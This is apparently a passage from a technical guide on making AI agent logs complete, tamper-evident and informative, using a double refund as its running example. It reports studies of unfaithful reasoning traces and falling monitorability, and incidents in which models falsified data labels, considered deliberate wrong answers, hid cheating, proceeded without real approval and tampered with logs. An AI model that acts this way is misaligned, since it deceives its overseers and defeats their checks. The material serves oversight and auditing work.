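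It is worth waiting for the log entry to be stored before issuing a refund. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested storage spread over distant sites and found that the approval steps, which pass through the log, added little time compared with the model's own work. A harness could reasonably wait for storage before any action that changes something, and queue entries about lookups and timings to be stored later.

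If storage can't keep up, the harness has to let the queue grow, drop entries, or pause the agent. Joshi describes the same three options for a display that reads too slowly, and his harness pauses the agent. A growing queue may eventually use up memory. If the harness drops entries, it should at least record the gap. AgentLoupe, for instance, marks captured text that it cut short or partly lost.

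If storage fails altogether, the harness must either halt, which leaves customers waiting, or continue without a record. Under LogAct's design it has to halt, because an intention must be in the log before the action can run. Halting is the better choice for payments, because without a record nobody could later establish what the agent had done with the money. The agent could continue looking up orders, since that changes nothing, and log the gap once storage returns.

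### Clocks and parallel branches

Within a single log, the positions of entries reliably show their order. LogAct orders entries by position and stores the ordinary time beside it. Times alone are not precise enough to establish order. Joshi warns that a test of whether an agent obeyed a stop command can go wrong if events logged in the same millisecond as the command are counted as coming after it.

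Separate logs have no common sequence. If the payment service's clock is three seconds slow, its log may record refund 901 at 14:02:09, two seconds before the harness requested it. The parent reference from span 7 to span 5 still shows that the request came first.

Parallel calls cause a different problem, because their results can return in any order. A harness that assigns the first result to the first open call will mismatch them whenever the second call finishes first, so Joshi matches results by call identifier. This can fail too, because weak models sometimes send blank or duplicate identifiers, and a retried reply may reuse those of the abandoned attempt. The harness can avoid both problems by issuing its own identifiers. LogAct avoids them by allowing only one action at a time, which gives up the speed of parallel work.

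### How much text to store

Models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often about four characters long in English. Suppose a run has 50 model calls and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt. The first prompt contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 100,000. If the harness saves the full prompt every time, it stores

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × (50 × 51 ÷ 2) = 2,550,000 tokens.

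If an agent makes 50 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the prompt, a log that saves only the additions stores 50 × 2,000 = 100,000 tokens, or about 0.4 megabytes at four bytes per token. A log that saves the full prompt for every call takes 25.5 times as much space, or about 10 megabytes. In general, for *n* calls that each add the same amount, saving full prompts takes (*n* + 1) ÷ 2 times as much space.

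*AgentRewind* (2026), a system for returning agents to an earlier point in a run, stores the request messages with every model call, while LogAct saves only what was added since the previous call. LogAct's record of a simple 30-second programming task took about 80 kilobytes, of which 70 were the standing instructions, so saving those instructions at every call would have multiplied the total.

Additions are harder to read back. To reconstruct the fortieth prompt, a reader has to combine the first 40 additions in order, and one missing entry leaves every later prompt incomplete. As a compromise, the harness could also save the full prompt at every tenth call. In this run, that would add 20,000 + 40,000 + 60,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 tokens, for a total of 400,000.

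The calculation also assumes that the prompt only grows. Long-running harnesses shorten it, so a prompt rebuilt from a log of additions will be wrong unless the log also records what the harness removed.

### When the harness moves or rewrites state

In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Shah and Kathrotia argue that logs of prompts and tool calls miss many failures that occur when a harness moves information. They distinguish four places that hold an agent's information: the current prompt, the history of the run, the memory kept between runs, and the outside world. They list eight kinds of transfer, each of which should produce a log entry.

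| Transfer | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Outside text enters the prompt | Its source, how far to trust it, and a hash |
| Context assembly | The harness loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories | A hash of each, and which memories it admitted |
| Compaction | A summary replaces older text | Rules and identifiers kept or dropped, and a link to the full text |
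| Memory write | The agent saves a note for later runs | The note's source, its writer and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved notes | The original notes, and any that the merger replaced |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, approval, and how often the approval has served |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | What it restored, and which effects had already taken place |
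| Delegation | Another agent receives part of the task | Task, text and permissions passed on, and the result |

Compaction can lose the facts that matter most. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. In the refund case, the summary "refund timed out, try again" would omit key k-41 and the fact that the outcome of call A is unknown. Joshi's harness therefore reloads standing rules from their files, keeps the user's typed messages word for word up to a size limit, and restores facts it measured itself. But he found signs that a decision the user made by clicking an option could disappear, because the harness stored the click as a tool result.

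Consolidating an agent's saved notes can turn a claim into a rule. Suppose the agent has saved one customer's claim that the shop always refunds delivery costs. If the harness merges that note with others and drops its source, a future run may treat the claim as the shop's policy. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. If the log recorded the merge, an investigator could trace the claim back to the customer.

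Rollback can remove the evidence of an action without reversing it. If the harness returns the conversation to 14:02:05, the prompt no longer mentions call A, but the payment service may still pay the refund. An approval that the agent has already used may also look unused. The log and the count of times each approval has been used therefore have to be stored outside anything a rollback restores. The model's server may also still hold intermediate calculations from the removed text. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these calculations changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was gone from the prompt.

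Recording the transfers takes little time, and the entries are small. Shah and Kathrotia built a wrapper for each kind of transfer and ran the wrappers 20,000 times in total. Seven of them had median times of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, and the one for compaction took 81.6. The entries averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers would take about half a megabyte, not counting the full text, which is stored elsewhere.

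Shah and Kathrotia also ran 240 test trajectories, half of them with planted faults such as a dropped constraint or a reused approval. The full transfer records exposed 98.3% of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%, and records in the style of OpenTelemetry's conventions exposed 23.3% but wrongly flagged 35% of the sound runs. The comparison favours the transfer records, because the faults were planted in the transfers those records describe and the other two logs lacked the necessary fields. Simple comparisons without a model exposed 91.7% of the faulty runs. They missed only the cases where a summary had lost a constraint through rewording, and checking for those takes another model call at each compaction.

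## Recording why the agent acted

Entries 2 and 4 of the refund log show that the model requested both refunds, which rules out the harness's retry logic. But they don't show why the model requested the second. It may have been retrying after the timeout, or have misread an instruction. The customer has two identical charges, so if version 18 of the shop's instructions included the sentence "Refund duplicate charges in full", a model could take it to mean that it should refund both.

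The shop needs to know which explanation is right, because it would fix a careless retry by making the harness reuse the key, and a misreading by rewriting the sentence. Entry 4 labels call B "retry of A", but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the label is only the harness's classification of the call.

### Five meanings of "why"

An answer to "why did the agent do that?" may refer to any of five things, and each needs its own field or method.

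| Meaning | In the refund case | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and authority | The customer asked for a refund, and the shop allows refunds of up to $100 each | Whether the agent was allowed to act | What led it to act |
| Information in front of the model | The prompt before call B, with the timeout error and the ambiguous sentence | What could have influenced the model | Which part did |
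| Reasoning trace | "The request timed out, so I'll try again" | What the model wrote before acting | That the written reason led to the act |
| Later explanation | The agent's answer when the shop asks about the second refund | What the agent told people | What happened before the act |
| Goal inferred from many runs | The agent often repeats refunds after timeouts, and rarely otherwise | A tendency | The cause of one particular refund |

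The record of authority is the same under both explanations, since each $80 refund was within the limit. The prompt is more useful because it can rule out explanations. If the harness had never passed the timeout error to the model, the model couldn't have been reacting to it. Here, the prompt contained both the error and the ambiguous sentence, so either could have influenced the model.

The model produces each new piece of text from the text before it, so a reasoning trace written before a call could have affected that call, whereas a later explanation could not, even if it contains the same words. The later explanation can also be false. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, describes tests by the research organisation Apollo Research in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When testers asked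 follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

Behaviour over many runs can reveal a pattern that no single trace contains, but more than one goal could explain it. An agent that repeats refunds after timeouts might be trying to make sure the customer gets paid, or to finish the task quickly. People can disagree about motive even when the record is large, as they do about the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

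### Hint experiments

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the model's output. Since they can't observe those factors directly, they plant one and check whether the trace mentions it. Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, summarises the results and repeats the test on 12 openly available models. His version has four steps:

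1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count it as influenced.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of influenced answers.

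When models used a hint in Anthropic's experiments, their reasoning traces disclosed it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so a detailed trace isn't necessarily complete. When further training made models exploit hints more often, their traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

Young found higher rates than Anthropic did. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the models acknowledged the hint in their traces 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic tested it, and that his criteria for an acknowledgement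 were broader.

The grading criteria matter a great deal. Young graded the same answers in two ways. In the first, a judge model decided whether the trace depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched the traces for keywords and sent only those without a match to a panel of three judge models.

| Hint | Single judge | Word search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
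| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer hidden in the question's data tags | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer expected by the grading program | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer from a stolen key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A trace can mention the professor and then present the answer as the model's own work. A word search counts that as an acknowledgement, but a judge may not. Young also ran each question only once with each hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, although his settings limited random variation.

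Both experiments examine only cases where the trace omits something that influenced the model. They don't measure how often a trace cites something that had no influence. In the refund case, the shop therefore has good reason not to dismiss the ambiguous sentence just because the trace omits it. But the experiments don't show how often a trace would be wrong when it gives the timeout as the cause.

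Young also compared the traces with the final answers, using a rougher word count. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A harness that saves only the final answer would lose most of these mentions.

There is less evidence on agents, whose work differs greatly from answering multiple-choice questions. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research suggesting that an agent's plans and its reasons for using tools may be plausible justifications that didn't determine the outcome. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined simulated agents and found that they generally carried out the decisions they stated. The problem arose earlier, when they drew the wrong conclusion from their own reasoning.

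In the same paper, the measured mismatch between statement and action varied about tenfold depending on how the statement was extracted. Using a simple program to infer the decision from free text gave very different results from reading an explicit tag that marked the decision. A harness should therefore record the decision in its own field if the log will be used to compare decisions with actions.

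### Useful without being complete

An incomplete trace can still help a reader. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why traces often reveal what a model is doing.

One reason is that a long chain of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, must pass through the trace at some point. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the Transformer, which processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move from later layers back to earlier ones only if the model writes it as text and then reads it. People can usually understand the trace because models learn to write from human language.

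The other reason the trace can be informative is that models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But training can change this habit. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good, or for keeping it short, could make the trace less informative. New designs that do more of the reasoning without text could have the same effect. They also stress that even on hard tasks, the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

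Repeating a refund takes very little reasoning. The refund agent could have sent call B without writing anything about it, so any useful sentence in its trace was written out of habit, not because the agent needed it. An agent planning an elaborate fraud over many steps would be more likely to need written reasoning, so its trace would be more likely to reveal the fraud.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a reader can work out a particular fact about the model's behaviour from its trace. A model doing long multiplication might not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace would be incomplete, but a reader who knows the product could still follow it. Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to measure.

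A log needs to meet the same looser standard. It should record enough for the shop to tell whether call B was a retry or came from a misreading, but it doesn't need to include every calculation that preceded the call.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tests monitorability by having one model perform a task and a second model answer a question about what the first did. The question may be whether a planted change, such as a hint, affected the first model's answer. It may also be which steps that model took, or whether its work has some property, such as cheating on a programming test. The second model may receive only the trace, only the actions, or everything. Its score depends on both the cases it catches and the cases it correctly clears, so a model that flagged everything would not score well.

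OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitorability was lower in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, scores based on the trace alone were lower at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra's traces were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. Most of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared the longer traces of both models.

The gap remained in two tests, where the planted change shifted Astra's answers but the reason in the trace appeared independent of that change. This is the most worrying result for anyone reading a log, because such a trace looks complete.

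Scores based on actions alone were higher for Astra than for Sol, though OpenAI attributes part of the difference to quirks of the tests. Scores based on everything, including the trace, were generally lower for Astra. Even so, a reader with the trace did substantially better than one with only the actions.

OpenAI also measured how well models control their own traces by giving them instructions such as to write only in lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but is fairly confident that it did not put significant pressure on the traces by grading them directly. A model that can shape its trace on request might also be able to shape it for other reasons, which makes the trace less trustworthy as evidence.

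The shorter and less informative traces also appeared in tests where OpenAI did not tell the model to avoid detection, so they matter for ordinary logs. OpenAI stresses in its announcement that its findings come largely from tests with that instruction, and that Astra respects safety restrictions more often than Sol. These are fair caveats about the risk of sabotage.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers and can do more work between written words. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes didn't cause Astra's increased control over its traces. The safety experts Fortune interviewed were mainly worried that other companies would copy the design and take it further. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for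 keeping traces monitorable.

A log should therefore record the state of the trace as well as its text. If the reasoning field is empty, the entry should show whether the model wrote nothing, the supplier withheld the trace, or the harness failed to save it. The log should also label summaries and include the model's reasoning setting, since a lower setting may produce a shorter trace.

### Agent Execution Records

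Different models write out their reasoning in different ways, so traces are hard to compare across runs. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose an Agent Execution Record, in which the agent fills in set fields while it works. They illustrate it with an agent that investigates a database failure:

- Each plan has a version number and a rationale. If the agent revises the plan, the record names the step that prompted the revision. In the example, the agent changes its plan after finding that one of three machines isn't accepting connections.
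- Each step has an intent (the purpose of the action), the tool calls, an observation (what the agent concluded from the result) and an inference (what it will do next).
- The verdict contains the conclusion, a confidence score, the steps that support it, and any rejected alternatives with the step that ruled each one out. The agent concludes that the machine ran out of memory, and rejects a fault in the network's address system because an earlier check had found that system healthy.

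The record also identifies the people or systems that delegated the task, and the documents that actually entered the prompt.

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can reliably work out an agent's intent from its tool calls afterwards. One run might check the machines' connections because its plan covers each part of the system in turn, and another might make the same call because of a code in an error message. The model's replies may still contain written reasons, but reasons extracted from a thousand runs would be phrased in a thousand different ways.

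The agent writes these fields itself, so the proposal adds an independent check of its actions. One program records every tool request and reply, another records the commands the agent runs, and a third records file changes. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. After the run, a separate program compares them with the agent's record and produces a fidelity score between 0 and 1.

The score combines how many of the captured calls appear in the agent's record, how often the tool names match, and how many calls the agent invented or left out. The comparison also covers the values sent with each call, so it would catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region but searches Ashburn. Vispute and Kadam don't give a formula for combining these measures, so two systems could report the same score for different faults.

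Here is how the comparison would treat four possible records of the double refund:

| Agent's record | Independent capture | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| One refund call for $80 | Two calls for $80 | One hidden call |
| Two calls for $80 | One call for $80 and one for $60 | One wrong amount |
| Two calls for $80, second intent "retry after timeout" | Two calls for $80 | Full match |
| Two calls for $80, second intent "refund the other charge" | Two calls for $80 | Full match |

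The last two records give incompatible reasons but get the same perfect score. The comparison can show that the agent reported its actions accurately, but not why it took them. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this, and list the risk that agents will write tidy explanations afterwards or fill the fields with plausible but empty phrases.

They also suggest checking whether actions fit their stated purpose. If an agent says it will rule out a network fault, the captured log should contain a network test. This check would expose some false reasons, but it couldn't show which reason the refund agent had, because its second call fits both possible reasons equally well.

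Another weakness of the intent field is that the agent writes it for a reader, as it does its final answer, and Young found far fewer acknowledgements in answers than in traces. Nobody has tested whether Agent Execution Records have the same problem, but storing them in place of the trace would be unwise.

Vispute and Kadam reply that doctors' case notes are also self-reported and are still useful for audits. That is a reasonable defence of collecting the fields, especially for finding patterns across many runs, but it doesn't show how often the fields are accurate. They plan to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, but the proposal includes no results yet.

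### Replaying a run with one change

A replay can test an explanation without relying on the agent's own account. If the timeout led to the second refund, removing the timeout should make the second refund less likely. If the ambiguous sentence led to it, rewriting the sentence should. The test has four steps:

1. Restore the prompt as it stood after entry 3, before the model wrote any reasoning about call B.
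2. Run the model from that point many times and count how often it requests another refund.
3. Change one part of the prompt, leave everything else alone, and run the model the same number of times.
4. Compare the two shares.

The investigator should restart the model before its reasoning about call B. If the prompt already contained "I'll try again", the model would probably follow that sentence whatever the investigator changed. The harness should also stop before sending the request, so that no money moves.

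Suppose the shop runs three versions 30 times each. These counts are invented:

| Version | Runs with another refund request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| Timeout replaced by a confirmation of the first refund | 2 of 30 | 7% |
| Timeout kept, sentence changed to "Refund only the extra charge" | 20 of 30 | 67% |

Guan and colleagues use the same comparison in their tests, also with 30 runs of each version. They estimate the effect as

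effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀,

where *p*₁ is the share with the suspected cause present and *p*₀ the share without it. For the timeout, this is 0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63. For the original wording, it is 0.70 − 0.67 = 0.03.

Chance alone can produce a small difference. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if the shop repeated the whole test, is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

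where *n* is the number of runs of each version. It comes to about 0.10 for the timeout and 0.12 for the wording. Guan and colleagues require an effect to exceed 1.96 standard errors. The timeout's effect easily does, and the wording's doesn't. With only 30 runs, however, the test could miss a real effect of 0.2, so it can't fully clear the sentence.

Based on these counts, the timeout probably caused the second refund. Dividing the effect by *p*₁ gives 0.63 ÷ 0.70 = 0.90, so about nine in ten of the repeated refunds in the original version would not have occurred without the timeout. This supports a trace that lists the timeout as the cause, but the customer's refund could still be among the remaining tenth.

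An investigator can also test the trace itself. Young describes earlier experiments at Anthropic in which researchers cut traces short, reworded them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The results varied considerably between tasks. If the refund agent sends call B no matter what its trace contains, the written reason probably had little effect on that choice.

An investigator who tests many possible causes can mistake random variation for an effect. Guan and colleagues point out that when a change has no effect, about half of the estimates will still be above zero by chance. Anyone who tries 40 changes and reports the largest estimates will probably report some noise. To avoid this, they use 60% of the runs to choose which effects to measure and the other 40% to measure them. This removed an apparent decline in monitorability from one of their tests, where the model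 had mostly stopped the behaviour they were trying to detect.

The replay also needs the same model. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the exact version, the random seed (the number that starts the random choices) and the temperature, a setting for how much the model's output varies. A supplier may retire or update a model within months, and a replay on its successor tests the successor rather than the model that acted. Vispute and Kadam propose such replays for another purpose, to find out how a new model would have handled old cases.

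Longer replays need tools that can respond to new calls, because recorded results work only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If it makes a different call, there is no recorded reply, and sending the call to the real service could cause harm or return current data instead of data from the time of the original run. OpenAI had a language model simulate the tools instead. The company took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra regenerate the last turn.

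The simulation was good but imperfect. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in its traces in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the original runs, which came from several models. A model may behave differently if it detects a replay, so investigators should check the new traces for signs that it has. A refund replay that stops at the next request avoids simulated tools, but the model may still notice that somebody has edited the prompt.

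### Whether to store reasoning

The main argument for storing traces is that other records often don't show whether an agent made a mistake or acted deliberately. Kirgis and colleagues cite a trace in which OpenAI's o3 model considered giving wrong answers on purpose because it expected a penalty for doing too well on physics questions. From a score alone, a reader couldn't tell deliberate wrong answers from ignorance.

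Traces can also show what an agent noticed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated security tasks and found that it often asked the user for permission. In some runs it then went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even though it had identified them as automated in its trace. An investigator who saw only the actions might have concluded that the agent mistook the messages for approval.

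One argument against storing traces is that they are unreliable, and a fluent but false reason may mislead a court or a manager more than an empty field would. Traces can also contain customers' private details or guesses about them. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacting sensitive material from incident reports while keeping fuller logs for investigators, which would also work for traces.

Developers could also make traces less reliable as evidence by training on them. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI study which found that penalising models for writing about cheating could lead them to hide it. Korbak and colleagues worry that even showing traces to users could create pressure to make the traces look safe, although they take no position on whether developers should show them. A developer that stores traces for investigations should keep them out of the data it uses to reward or penalise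 the model.

On balance, the harness should store the trace for any action that changes something outside the agent, with tighter access than the rest of the log. It should save the model's exact words, label them as the model's output, and keep them separate from any later explanation. For the refund, the entry for call B might hold "The request timed out, so I'll try again" as the trace and "not tested" as the status of that explanation. If the shop later runs a replay, it can add the counts in a new entry without changing the original wording.

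## Making sure the log is complete and true

If the shop and the payment service argue over who should bear the lost $80, the shop will offer its six log entries as evidence. The payment service then has to decide whether to believe them, which depends on three separate properties:

- Nobody has changed the log since the harness wrote it.
- The log is complete, meaning that every event it should cover has an entry.
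- Each entry was true when the harness wrote it.

A log can have any of these properties without the others. If an employee changes "Effect: unknown" in entry 3 to "Effect: failed", which makes the retry look reasonable, a log that was complete and true has been altered. If the harness crashes before storing entry 3, the log is unaltered but incomplete. If a bug makes the harness write $60 for an $80 refund, the entry is false from the start.

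The financial auditing standard ISA 315 makes a similar distinction between occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (the records include every event). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows this distinction. Cryptography helps a lot with the first of the three properties and very little with the other two.

### Chaining the refund entries

A log is tamper-evident if a later change to it leaves a detectable sign. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, accept either tamper-evident or read-only entries in an audit trail. The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, in which the harness computes a fingerprint (another name for a hash) from each entry and the fingerprint before it:

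*f*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *f*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *f*ᵢ is its fingerprint, and H is the hash function. Since nothing comes before the first entry, *f*₀ is a fixed value such as zero.

Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are so long that nobody can in practice find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a simpler function, a number stands for the content of each refund entry. The function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the entry's number, and keeps the last three digits. For entry 3, the previous fingerprint is 977 and the entry's number is 733. This gives 31 × 977 + 733 = 31,020, whose last three digits are 020, so the new fingerprint is 20.

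| Entry | Content as a number | Original fingerprint | Entry 3 edited, chain recomputed | Entry 3 deleted, chain recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 205 | 977 | 977 | 977 |
| 3 | 733 (268 after the edit) | 20 | 555 | None |
| 4 | 118 | 738 | 323 | 405 |
| 5 | 560 | 438 | 573 | 115 |
| 6 | 947 | 525 | 710 | 512 |

Suppose the employee edits entry 3 and does nothing else. A reader who recomputes its fingerprint gets 555 but finds 20 in the log, so the chain is broken. If the employee also replaces 20 with 555, the break moves to entry 4, where the reader computes 323 and finds 738. To remove the break, the employee has to recompute every later fingerprint.

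Recomputing the fingerprints takes a fraction of a second. An employee who can rewrite the whole file can delete entry 3, renumber the rest and produce the last column, in which every fingerprint is correct. The log no longer contains the timeout, and the only sign of the deletion is the final fingerprint, which is now 512 instead of 525. A reader who doesn't know the original number can't tell that an entry is missing. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on a free logging package by the programmer Brian Kuan, describes the same trick with a whole day's records.

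The chain can fail to expose a change to its last entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Each entry in their design stores only the fingerprint of the entry before it. The chain exposed nine of the edits but missed the one to the last entry, because no later entry covered it.

A developer also has to decide what goes into the fingerprint, since anyone with access can change whatever it leaves out without changing the fingerprint. One research database, described later in this section, computes its fingerprints from the content and sequence number of each row but not the time. In the refund log, that would leave the times of the timeout and the retry unprotected. The harness must also write the same entry in the same form every time. If it lists the amount before the order number one time and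 after it the next, the fingerprints will differ even though nobody has changed the data.

### Signatures, witnesses and public anchors

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a fingerprint, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. If the shop signs 525, an intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for 512.

The protection depends on where the private key is kept. If it is on the machine where the agent runs, an agent or intruder that takes over the machine can sign a false chain. *HANSARD*, a proposed design for systems of many agents, gives the keys to separate recording programs and stores those keys in protected hardware (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026). TRACE, one of the standards compared later, also includes hardware-attested records. A key held by the shop's security team protects the log from the agent,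 but the payment service still has to trust the shop.

An outside witness reduces the need for that trust. It periodically stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint, which are 6 and 525 for the refund run. If the shop later presents only five entries, with a final fingerprint of 512, neither number matches. If it presents the edited version, the count matches but the fingerprint doesn't.

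The witness has to be someone the reader trusts. According to Help Net Security, a witness that a company runs itself proves nothing to the company's customers. Kuan has an interest in this argument because he plans to fund his work with a paid witness service, but it is correct. A customer could also be the witness, without a paid service. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that anyone who holds a later record, or a past statement of what was then the latest fingerprint, can detect a removal. The shop could therefore print the latest fingerprint on the customer's refund confirmation.

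A witness protects only the log entries made before it last stored the numbers. If it stores them at 14:00 and 15:00, the shop can rewrite the record of the whole 14:30 refund run before 15:00 without detection. For an agent that handles money, the harness should send the numbers at least at the end of each run.

A dishonest shop could also keep two chains, showing one to the witness and the other to the customer. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for sealing records of agent runs, has several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it. It also adds a trusted timestamp, a signed statement from an outside service that a fingerprint existed at a certain time. A timestamp alone wouldn't solve the problem, since the shop could have both chains timestamped.

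Public anchoring replaces the chosen witness with a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and publish one fingerprint per batch. To compute it, they combine the events' fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. It lets the shop prove that one entry belongs to a batch of 128 by supplying seven other fingerprints, without showing anyone the other 127 entries. The published fingerprint for batch *t* is

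*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁),

where *M*ₜ is the top of that batch's tree. Each published fingerprint depends on the one before it, so a missing batch is obvious. In tests where a second recorder produced a rival version of the log, the chain and the trees exposed none of the ten rival versions, and comparison with the published fingerprints exposed all ten.

Recording each event with the full system took about 48 microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of events unprotected. Batches of 10 would shorten that to 10 seconds but raise the cost on the second network to $22.95.

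| Method | What it adds | Whom the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain alone | Exposes edits by anyone who doesn't recompute the chain | Everyone who can rewrite the log |
| Signature with a key outside the agent | Exposes rewriting by the agent or an intruder | The holder of the key |
| Outside witness | Exposes rewriting by the shop, up to the last checkpoint | The witness |
| Several witnesses signing together | Prevents the shop from showing different versions to different readers | The witnesses not to conspire |
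| Public anchoring | Gives a reference that nobody had to agree on in advance | The blockchain to keep running, and the shop to keep the entries |

Most shops don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage enough for internal audits, and suggest that an agreed timestamp service may be cheaper and simpler for two companies that already work together. They see a use for public anchoring in disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that anyone reading an append-only log on the shop's own systems still has to trust the shop. It is therefore worth keeping a copy of the fingerprint outside the shop.

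None of these methods can detect that the harness failed to record an event. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

### Keeping the agent away from its log

An agent that can run commands can usually change any file its account has permission to change. If that includes its own log, readers can't rely on any entry, because they can't tell whether the agent altered it. The agent could also delete the log by accident, for example with a careless command to free up disk space.

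Sardianos and colleagues write that "the record is produced by the suspects". Agents sometimes tamper with logs, as some did in the Hugging Face break-in.

The agent should have no write access to its log. The harness or another recorder copies the agent's words and tool calls into the log, and the agent never gets the password or an account that can reach the storage. The log should be on another machine, or at least under another account, and the recorder should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

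Even if a log's entries can't be changed or deleted, a writer may be able to add false ones. *Hearsay*, a study of whether outsiders can check agent logs (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), used a database that refused changes and deletions. At first, the harness and an outside recorder shared one account, so the harness could have added entries in the recorder's name. None of the harnesses did, and for later runs each writer had an account that could add entries only under its own name. The database's owner could still remove these protections, so a reader has to trust the owner or hold a fingerprint of the log kept outside the database.

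Sardianos and colleagues also have each recorder number its entries. If a log jumps from 57 to 59, a reader knows entry 58 is missing, and an alarm can go off as soon as entry 59 arrives. Numbering doesn't reveal events that never reached the recorder.

Once an intruder fully controls the machine that records the log, new entries are worthless as evidence. Entries from before the break-in remain trustworthy if the machine had already sent their fingerprints elsewhere, which is another reason to send fingerprints often.

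### Sealed but false

Even a log that the agent can't alter may contain errors, because the harness that writes it can be wrong. Dai and colleagues call a record "hearsay" if no one can check it without trusting the software that wrote it. They searched 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for records that an outsider could check independently. They left out Claude Code because its source isn't public.

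None of the 16 frameworks had such a record. Three kept an append-only log, but in each case the framework itself wrote the log, and one also computed a checksum for it. The other 13 had nothing similar. A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the last, so the finding that none qualified doesn't depend on one model's judgement.

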